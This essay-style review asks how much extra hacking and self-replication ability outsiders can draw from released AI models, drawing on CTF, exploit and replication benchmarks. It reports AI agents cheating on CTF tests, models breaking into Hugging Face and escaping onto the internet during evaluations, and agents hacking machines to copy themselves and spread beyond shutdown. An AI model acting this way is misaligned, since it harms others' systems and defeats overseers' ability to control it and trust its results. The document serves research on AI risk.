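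This result fits the commercial claim poorly. Companies pay for penetration testing, and the average American tester earns about $125,000 a year, according to the study, whereas CTF challenges have no customers. If the gains came from labs neglecting unprofitable abilities, outsiders should have found at least as much room for improvement on CTF challenges as on a live network. The pattern fits better with labs bringing out abilities that are easy to grade, because experts had to judge every finding from the university network and the work lasted for hours. However, ARTEMIS is only one scaffold, and one made for CTF challenges might have produced larger gains on them.

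### Model and method in Palisade's 2024 result

A year earlier, outsiders had found large gains on CTF challenges. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 challenges from a practice site for high-school students. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), another Palisade study, reported solving 95% of them with fairly simple software. It compared this with 29% in a test by Google DeepMind, 40% in the original InterCode work and 72% for a more elaborate agent called EnIGMA.

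Those comparisons involve several changes at once. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, and the original InterCode result came from GPT-4, while Palisade mainly used the newer GPT-4o. The studies also left out different challenges. Palisade dropped 15, most of which needed websites that no longer existed, so its 95% is 81 out of 85. Palisade's other runs on those 85 challenges make it possible to separate the effect of the model from that of the method.

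| Scaffold | Model | Attempts | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Original | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 |
| Original | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Palisade's best | GPT-4o only | 5 | 79 |
| Palisade's best | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 5 | 81 |
| Palisade's best | GPT-4o-mini, with o1-preview for planning | 5 | 71 |

With GPT-4o alone, the better scaffold solved 36 more challenges in five attempts than the original had solved in ten with the same model. Adding OpenAI's stronger o1-preview as a planner brought only two more, so nearly all of the gain came from the better scaffold rather than the stronger model. This is one of the clearest early cases of outsiders finding a large amount of hacking ability in a released model.

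The improvements were mostly mundane. Palisade let the agent see its full history, gave it more turns, installed the programs it kept trying to use, and asked it to write down its reasoning before each action. When Turtayev and colleagues removed one part at a time, the largest loss from a software change was eight challenges, which came from removing a feature that made GPT-4o give its commands in a fixed format.

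In the original scaffold, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4. The scaffold let an agent see only a short history and act ten times, and limits like these can apparently make a newer model look worse than an older one. Something similar may have happened when OpenAI found no improvement from o3 to GPT-5, although OpenAI's harness was much better than this one.

Leaked answers probably account for a small part of Palisade's score. The agents sometimes submitted the right string for the wrong challenge, and when Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to guess without doing the work, it guessed nine answers correctly. Seven of those took only one or two turns and may have been easy to guess. Without all nine, GPT-4o would still have solved 70 of 85 challenges.

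OpenAI's own results for GPT-4o were much lower. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model solved 19% of high-school challenges, none at university level and 1% at professional level, with ten attempts at each. Palisade's 79 out of 85 came from different challenges, and OpenAI had already given the model hacking tools and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. Harder challenges, rather than a post-release gain, may therefore explain much of the difference between the 19% and Palisade's result.

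### What $36 of computing added to an open model

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how cheaply an attacker could improve a fixed starting model. The Princeton-led team used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a coding model whose weights anyone can download, and allowed eight hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, at a total cost of less than $36. They tried five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more steps in each attempt, rewriting the prompt after a failure, fine-tuning the model on its own successes, and having the model redesign its scaffold. None of the five used a stronger model or outside advice.

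On 36 challenges from InterCode-CTF, the starting agent succeeded 58% of the time on one attempt. The best use of the budget was rewriting the prompt, which raised this to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Qwen reviewed its last failed attempt and wrote itself better instructions, which took only one extra call to the model. Fine-tuning on 33 successful transcripts also helped on new challenges. But training on the same transcripts ten times instead of five made the model's attempts more alike, and extra attempts helped less.

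Part of the improvement comes from how success is counted, because the starting score is for one attempt, while the best score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Wei and colleagues describe the effect of extra attempts with a curve that can be written as exp(−c/kᵇ), where k is the number of attempts and b and c are positive numbers that depend on the model and the tasks. For example, if b is 0.5 and c is 0.545, the success rate is 58% with one attempt, 76% with four and 87% with sixteen, so the first three extra attempts add 18 points and the next twelve add 11.

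OpenAI's pass@12 score for GPT-5 already included most of the gain from repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's earlier tests of o3 had left out other methods, such as letting the model revise its prompt. Some of those methods also need a target that the attacker can reset. On a live network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the defenders, so an attacker has to prepare in advance and may get only one try.

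The study shows that a lab's launch score can be well below what the model can achieve on a small budget. Wei and colleagues didn't spend the same $36 on coding tasks, so the study doesn't show that hacking has more room for improvement than profitable abilities do. They argue that hacking is unusually easy to improve because success is obvious and pays well, but success is just as obvious for programs with automatic tests.

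### OpenAI's own gain three months later

OpenAI itself produced the largest improvement on its CTF challenges. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Because these are different models, the increase doesn't measure what GPT-5 could have done with better software. But by November, the August result was no longer a useful guide to the capabilities OpenAI's customers could buy.

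The new model was a coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) says the company trained it on real software engineering work, such as reviewing code and building websites. It was also the first model OpenAI trained in compaction, the summarising of long sessions that later helped GPT-6 Astra with ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI linked the rise in hacking ability to models that could work alone for longer, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

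GPT-5 had seemed to lack persistence in both the cyber ranges and the university network. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix that for programmers, whose jobs can last for hours, and doing so may have improved the model's hacking too. If so, OpenAI could have neglected hacking in the summer of 2025 and still closed much of the gap by the autumn without trying to. But the card also mentions training in computer use, research and other fields, and OpenAI may have trained the model on security tasks as well, so the 49-point rise can't be credited to coding training alone.

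## Claude Mythos Preview and the market for cyber models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated hacking as a danger to test for. By June 2026 it had a separate model for security work and more than two dozen security and consulting firms as partners. Security is a useful test of whether sales drive elicitation, because demand grew quickly while the difficulty of grading stayed the same. If sales do drive elicitation, models should have improved at hacking once labs had a reason to sell it, and outsiders should have been able to draw out less additional ability. But a lab may start selling an ability because its models have already become good at it.

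### Security becomes a selling point

Anthropic seems to have been the first lab to work on cyber skills deliberately. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, it had a small research team improve the model's ability to find and patch flaws in code. Anthropic described Claude's earlier success at capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges as a by-product of building a generally useful assistant, and said it no longer wanted to rely on general progress alone. CyberScoop quoted the company as focusing on skills that help defenders, "as opposed to dominantly offensive capabilities".

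In December 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-5.2-Codex as a model for programming and "defensive cybersecurity". OpenAI also wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) that general improvements in its models carried over to specialised skills. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", and lists a CTF score in the same table as the coding scores.

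If OpenAI first trained a model directly to find vulnerabilities in early 2026, as that statement suggests, the jump in its CTF scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 probably came from something else, such as better performance in long coding sessions. The wording leaves some doubt, since a lab can train a model on security exercises without training it to find flaws in real software.

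Direct training didn't obviously produce a larger jump. The table below uses OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% | 43% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.0% | 77.3% | 37% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% | 31% |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming) | 76.0% | 81.4% | 23% |
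| SWE-Bench Pro | 56.4% | 56.8% | 1% |

The CTF score improved less than the scores on two general tests of computer work. It was also barely above the 76% GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored in November, although OpenAI may have changed the challenges or settings in between. Training a model to find flaws in large programs might help more on other security tasks, because a CTF challenge mostly tests breaking into a small, prepared target.

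OpenAI advertised the new ability and restricted it on the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but that OpenAI was delaying full API access, which would let customers automate the model's use at scale. Security professionals could apply to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 that day. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), an Anthropic team had given the model standard analysis tools and no special instructions, and it had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code. Anthropic also had a security product, Claude Code Security, which it said drew on more than a year of research into Claude's cybersecurity abilities. Both labs had therefore deliberately worked on security, at least defensive security, before April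 2026.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it offered access to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* names Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the members, alongside more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave members $100 million in credits and charged $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic noted in the model's system card that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

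Withholding a model that customers would pay for may have helped Anthropic commercially, though it doesn't look like a commercial decision. The announcement drew a lot of attention, and the credits introduced the model to some of the world's richest software buyers.

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in a program, and exploit development means writing something that uses the weakness to gain control. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was much larger in exploit development.

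| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: share of 1,507 known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| AISI network range: average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

The CyberGym scores come from the system card. The two exploit benchmarks, built mainly by university researchers, appeared after the launch. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on them. Every model in the main ExploitBench comparison used the same harness and 300-turn limit, so a special scaffold can't explain the difference. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts.

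Anthropic's own demonstration calls for more caution. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a later, more formal version of the test, nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. The model was very reliable, but the number of successes makes the range of flaws it exploited look wider than it was. Anthropic also switched off some of the browser's defences for the formal test.

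The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

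AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them. The result may understate the model's ability, since it was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing members was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks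 on which both models scored near the maximum.

The index mostly measures exploit development. Epoch AI was much less certain that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding them had also risen. Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. At that rate, the Glasswing credits alone would pay for about 5,000 such searches.

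### Daybreak and a model made for security

OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing is Daybreak. On 22 June 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced an expansion of the programme that included a security plug-in for Codex, a scheme for security companies to build on OpenAI's models, and the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to defenders it had vetted. OpenAI said that an earlier preview of the model had mainly reduced unnecessary refusals, while the full version was also more capable.

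| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro (long searches for flaws) | 63.1% | 69.8% |

These differences roughly measure how much more a lab can get out of a general model when it concentrates on security. The gain on ExploitGym is larger than it looks, because ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of exploit the test requires. If the true ceiling is 65%, GPT-5.5-Cyber closed about a third of the remaining gap. OpenAI didn't say how much of the gain came from further training and how much from fewer refusals, so the figures don't show how much unused ability GPT-5.5 already had.

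Buyers can't reliably compare these scores with Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.5's 25.95% on ExploitGym amounts to about 233 flaws, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's figure is for a two-hour limit and OpenAI gave no time limit for its own.

By this point security had become an ordinary product line. OpenAI said that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March, and that people had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. The sales came after the large improvement in CTF scores in autumn 2025, so it is hard to argue that customers caused it, though they may well have encouraged later improvements.

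### The dispute over where the skill came from

In Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They argued that understanding programs well enough to repair them also helps a model exploit them.

Some reports have overstated this claim by Carlini and colleagues. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. But a lab could train a model to find and patch flaws, see it become good at exploiting them, and truthfully say that it hadn't explicitly trained for exploitation.

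Anthropic was at least preparing to train models for defensive security work. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer*, public by January 2026, sought staff for "Cybersecurity RL" (reinforcement learning for security). A fuller copy describes the work as building training environments for secure coding and repairing vulnerabilities, and delivering the results into production training runs. An early version of Mythos Preview was in internal use by 24 February. The advertisement shows that a team existed, but not whether its environments were used to train that model.

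The system card's description of training mentions public web data, synthetic data and "substantial post-training", but not security tasks. This omission doesn't settle whether Anthropic trained for them, because the description also leaves out coding tasks, which Anthropic certainly trains for.

Some observers without inside information have proposed a rival explanation, that Mythos Preview was the first Anthropic model to receive serious reinforcement learning on hacking. Hacking suits this method very well because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, open-source software provides plenty of practice material, and the labs had already built isolated computers for training coding agents. Anthropic also had security exercises from its safety tests that it could turn into training environments. On this view, a sudden jump in a single ability usually means that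 a lab has started training for it, since larger models tend to bring modest gains across many abilities.

Carlini and colleagues provide some support for the point about grading. They focused on errors in how programs handle memory partly because software can confirm such errors automatically. All 112 of the memory errors that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real.

The size of the jump is weaker evidence of targeted training than it seems. Suppose an exploit requires ten independent steps, and a model has the same chance of completing each. With a 66% chance per step, it succeeds 1.6% of the time (0.66¹⁰). With an 84% chance, it succeeds 17.5% of the time. These rates are very close to those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, where they had 15 (1.7%) and 157 (17.5%) successes out of 898. Roughly halving the failure rate at each step is enough to produce the tenfold jump in this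 example, and Mythos Preview's failure rate on CyberGym was about half that of Opus 4.6, at 17% compared with 33%. The ten equal, independent steps are only illustrative, but general progress in coding could produce a spike in exploit development without any training aimed at it.

Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview scored above the trend of its earlier models on an index of hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It credited this to particular advances by its human researchers, which it declined to describe publicly. A broad improvement is consistent with security skills carrying over from general gains, but it doesn't rule out extra training on security.

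If the skill carried over from coding, the commercial claim is weaker, because labs could bring out a dangerous ability they had never tried to sell. A test for neglected abilities in unprofitable fields would miss such an ability. If Anthropic instead trained directly for hacking, it was following a growing market (or its own safety research), and the claim predicts the improvement.

The public evidence best fits a mixture of explanations. Anthropic had a team and a product for defensive security. Training a model to find and repair flaws would also help it exploit them, so commercial demand for defence may have raised offensive skill as a side effect.

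Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by listing the types of task it used in post-training. It would be more convincing if the lab repeated the post-training without any security tasks and measured how far the hacking scores fell. It could also test copies of the model saved during training to see whether exploit development improved along with coding or only after security tasks were added. Outsiders can't run either experiment, but they could train two copies of an open model for the same length of time, one on ordinary programming and one on security, and compare their hacking scores. The comparison would show how much training on ordinary programming can improve hacking, though not what Anthropic did.

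Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by July a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also far above the earlier trend. OpenAI had improved its models at coding and had openly begun to train them on vulnerabilities, so either could explain the result.

### How much outsiders still add

By then, the labs were testing their own models heavily. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs for cases where Claude had escaped onto the internet. The total number of security tests must be higher, because the review covered only runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and Anthropic later found a set that its search had missed.

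The figure is not as large as it sounds, because a single pass through CyberGym takes 1,507 runs and one of Anthropic's internal tests takes about 7,000. It is still far more work than most outside groups could do. Anthropic began such tests in February 2025 with a single benchmark of 40 challenges. It describes them as a step towards releasing models safely, so sales can't be the whole reason for them.

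Anthropic used a very simple scaffold to find most of the software flaws it presented in its Mythos Preview demonstration. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Code on an isolated computer and asked it in one paragraph to look for a vulnerability, then used another copy of the model to discard trivial reports. An outsider with access to the model could have set this up in an afternoon.

ExploitBench directly compares better scaffolds with better models. With the standard harness, Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model fully exploited any. One of the other models fully exploited two with a proprietary scaffold.

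XBOW's results support the same conclusion. The company's GPT-5 report had confused the effect of a new model with that of its scaffold, but XBOW later measured the share of vulnerabilities that different models missed. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports a miss rate of 40% for GPT-5 and 10% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better without a website's source code than GPT-5 did with it. OpenAI's work between the two models removed three-quarters of the misses, a larger improvement than most outside scaffolds in this field have achieved.

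XBOW was less impressed by Mythos Preview, saying it was excellent at reasoning about source code but less effective at exploiting the vulnerabilities it found. This seems to conflict with the exploit benchmarks, perhaps because XBOW mostly attacks websites, while those benchmarks use browser engines, operating systems and other programs that the model can run and inspect. Skill in one may not carry over fully to the other.

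Extra written advice also seems to help little. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTF challenges with the same tools and four amounts of guidance. With almost no guidance, the agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs (77.8%). With the fullest set of lessons and templates, about 36,000 tokens long, it succeeded in 39 of 45 (86.7%). The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.8 percentage points to a gain of 24.6. The study can't rule out a useful effect, particularly as the high starting score left little room for improvement.

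Chacko and colleagues compare this with a benchmark of similar written guidance across 11 fields. Guidance added an average of 16.2 points in that benchmark, but only 4.5 points in software engineering, compared with 51.9 in healthcare. The commercial claim predicts roughly this pattern, with outside guidance adding little in the field where labs compete hardest. Chacko and colleagues suggest instead that an agent needs less advice when its tools report quickly and exactly what went wrong. This is close to the ease-of-grading explanation, because a task with quick, exact feedback is also easy to grade during training.

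A scaffold can also organise the work of many agents, which can matter much more than supplying advice. CyberScoop describes a test in which Anthropic set agents to search 15 open-source projects. The agents found 21 vulnerabilities when they worked separately and 266 when they coordinated and shared information. The coordinated group used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the separate one, but still found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token. Anthropic published this months after announcing Mythos Preview, one of the two models in the study, so even the developer hadn't exhausted the gains from better scaffolding at launch.

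Similarly, ARTEMIS helped GPT-5 on a large network but hardly at all on CTF challenges. Searching fifteen projects, like working on a large network, requires dividing the work and avoiding duplication, and the scaffold can do both.

Older and cheaper models may also be more capable than their first scores suggest. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a particular flaw is easier than finding it in a huge program with no hint of where to look, so this doesn't show that the small models match Mythos Preview. But defenders can run many cheap copies in parallel. Albert Ziegler of XBOW told CyberScoop that cheap models, given more time, could now outperform expensive ones on some tasks, whereas six months earlier an open model would have got lost.

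The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provide the best evidence that earlier tools had already found many of the vulnerabilities. Volunteers and companies have examined curl's code unusually closely, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools had.

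Epoch AI, which cites this report, concluded that previous models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which findings were real and serious. But curl is an extreme case, because no model can find many flaws in a program that has few left. The result is therefore better evidence of how well outsiders had used earlier models on curl than of Mythos Preview's limits.

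### Refusals, rerouting and copied answers

Outsiders often can't measure a cyber model at full strength, because the version they can buy refuses or redirects the work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and added automatic monitors. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the monitors send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. A tester who didn't notice the switch could record GPT-5.2's score as GPT-5.3-Codex's, which on OpenAI's CTF challenges would be about 68% instead of 78%.

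The restrictions also affect legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledged that defenders and attackers could make the same request to find vulnerabilities, and that its safeguards might affect security professionals while it adjusted them. Anthropic planned similar limits for its public models. In its system card for Mythos Preview, it said it would block clearly prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms, and in many or most cases would also block writing exploits. It didn't block Glasswing members, because it had vetted them.

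A group that tests the restricted public version may conclude that the lab's launch score was inflated. A group that later gets trusted access may report a gain that the lab already knew about. Testers need the unrestricted model to make fair comparisons, and the labs decide who gets access to it.

Open models avoid this problem, but in July they were well behind. Epoch AI cited estimates that the open model GLM 5.2 had security skills between those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had come out four to seven months earlier. Researchers can use open models to measure how much a scaffold adds in general, but most still lack access to the most capable systems.

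Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models web search tools and tested them on 23 public CTF challenges. A language model and a separate program checked every transcript for cheating, and a person settled disagreements between them. With a neutral prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%.

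The neutral prompt did not forbid searching for solutions, so "cheating" is a harsh word for some of this behaviour. When the instructions forbade it most strictly, the share of all attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed at least one challenge dishonestly. Earlier audits found far lower rates, including 0.3% in one by the US standards agency NIST. Kouremetis used old public challenges and gave every agent internet access, which made published solutions unusually easy to find, so his rate shouldn't be applied to other tests without checking their transcripts.

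His averages show how comparisons before and after release can mislead. Suppose a lab tests a model offline and reports 26.1%, and an outsider then runs the same model with web search and reports 41.5%. The 15.4-point gain would look like evidence that the lab had neglected hacking, even though none of it came from better hacking.

Labs face the same problem in their own tests. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. Epoch AI described this as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. The score from such a run would not measure how well the models did the assigned task, but the break-in was strong evidence that they could hack. Epoch AI thought the earlier benchmark results had already given good reason to expect this.

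## Autonomous replication

Demand for security models grew so quickly that it is hard to tell whether sales caused the improvement in hacking or followed it. Autonomous replication avoids this problem, because labs have no customers for an agent that copies itself to new machines and keeps itself running. It is also fairly easy to grade, since a computer can check whether a new copy answers requests. If labs bring out only the abilities that sell or make good advertising, outsiders should be able to get much more replication ability out of a released model than its developer did.

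### What an agent would have to do

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, the code around the model and the software environment it runs in. Outside a test, the agent would also have to get computing power, by renting it with money it had obtained or breaking into someone else's machine. Once running, the copy would have to persist, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines as being able to move or restart on other machines so that no single person or company can easily shut it down.

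Customers pay for some of these skills. Companies want agents that can manage cloud servers and install software, and a busy online service needs several copies of a model running at once. In one of the two replication tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the agent has the ordinary job of balancing incoming requests across copies of a model. In the other, an automatic process regularly shuts services down to free up resources. An agent that resists shutdown is much harder to sell, and so is one that takes a closed model's weights from its developer.

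A closed model might replicate without stealing its own weights by teaching a new model to imitate it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small models can reproduce and evolve in principle, but concluded that replication by teaching is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. Open models don't face this obstacle, because anyone can download their weights.

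### RepliBench and the rise from 5% to 60%

AISI tests the separate skills with RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 task families. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once, so the result is a poor guide to reliability, as are OpenAI's pass@12 scores for GPT-5.

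The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four about 13% of the time.

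The five best models of summer 2025 were strongest at obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to set up a copy of themselves and to keep their access to the machine it ran on. The trouble keeping access fits the claim that commercial incentives decide which capabilities labs bring out, because few customers want an agent that resists being removed from a machine. The trouble setting up a copy fits less well, since installing a model on a new server is routine engineering work.

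### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade, the group that entered GPT-5 in live hacking competitions, published a test that combined hacking and copying. They gave an agent a single prompt and a machine that held a model's files. A second machine ran a web application with one deliberate flaw. The agent had to break into the second machine, copy the model and its scaffold there, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

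The open Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The success rates below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs refused | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4% | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 16 of 48 | 33% |
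| GPT-5 | 6% | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 29 of 36 | 81% |

Refusals matter a great deal for some of these models. If they counted as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate would be 15% instead of 33%.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next attack itself. At the 33% rate in the table, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, so we can't judge from this demonstration how reliably a model can spread. In a larger set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first target to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, although each target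 had a different flaw.

The conditions favoured the agents. The targets had no defensive software, and each web application held login details for the whole machine. The prompt named the target, which already had suitable chips for running the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the wild is probably finding machines with such chips that the agent can reach and break into.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. The experiment didn't require the agents to earn money or to survive an attempt to remove them, so Opus 4.6's 81% doesn't measure either ability.

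### Better at running servers

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. All three Claude models had the same scaffold and task, so their results show which skills improved from one model to the next. Each percentage below excludes runs with a refusal.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
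| Copied the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the model server | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answered requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Opus 4 already broke into this easy target every time, so better hacking can't explain the rise from 6% to 81%. Opus 4.5 was much better at moving the files, and Opus 4.6 was much better at getting the installed model to respond. Programmers and system administrators use both skills every day, so Anthropic had plenty of commercial reasons to improve them. Anthropic may also have trained on replication, but it didn't need to for these results, which look like carry-over from commercially useful skills.

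The results also suggest that a little outside help could have made a large difference. Opus 4.5 started the model server in 26 of 37 runs, but the copy answered requests in only six. If an outsider had written a reliable procedure for that last stage, the same model's success rate could have risen from 16% to 70%. This is an upper limit, because some servers may have had faults that a late fix couldn't repair.

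Qwen3.5-122B's scaffold split the job between two agents to save space in the model's working memory. The agent that broke in was supposed to start another to do the copying, but did so in only 15 of the 30 runs in which it had taken full control. If the scaffold had started the copying agent automatically, and the extra runs had gone as well as the other 15, the overall success rate would have doubled from 19% to 38%. Air and colleagues also identify this handoff as a step that better scaffolding might improve.

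### Small models on cheap devices

Anthropic published its own replication study in October 2026. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could spread across internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.

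The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that the simplified tests left out some security steps. Anthropic also stressed that it had not demonstrated a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had completed the whole sequence five months earlier, but it did so on powerful servers, in a scaffold that split the work between two agents, and it still failed in two-thirds of its runs. A household device has much less computing power, and the agent may have to work out how to run a model on unfamiliar hardware. These differences may explain why Palisade's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding.

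O'Reilly's objection about conspicuous transfers is weaker for small models. Palisade's copy of Qwen3.5-122B took up about 119 gigabytes, so a model with 9 billion parameters would need about 9 gigabytes at the same precision. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling over days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central machine to switch off.

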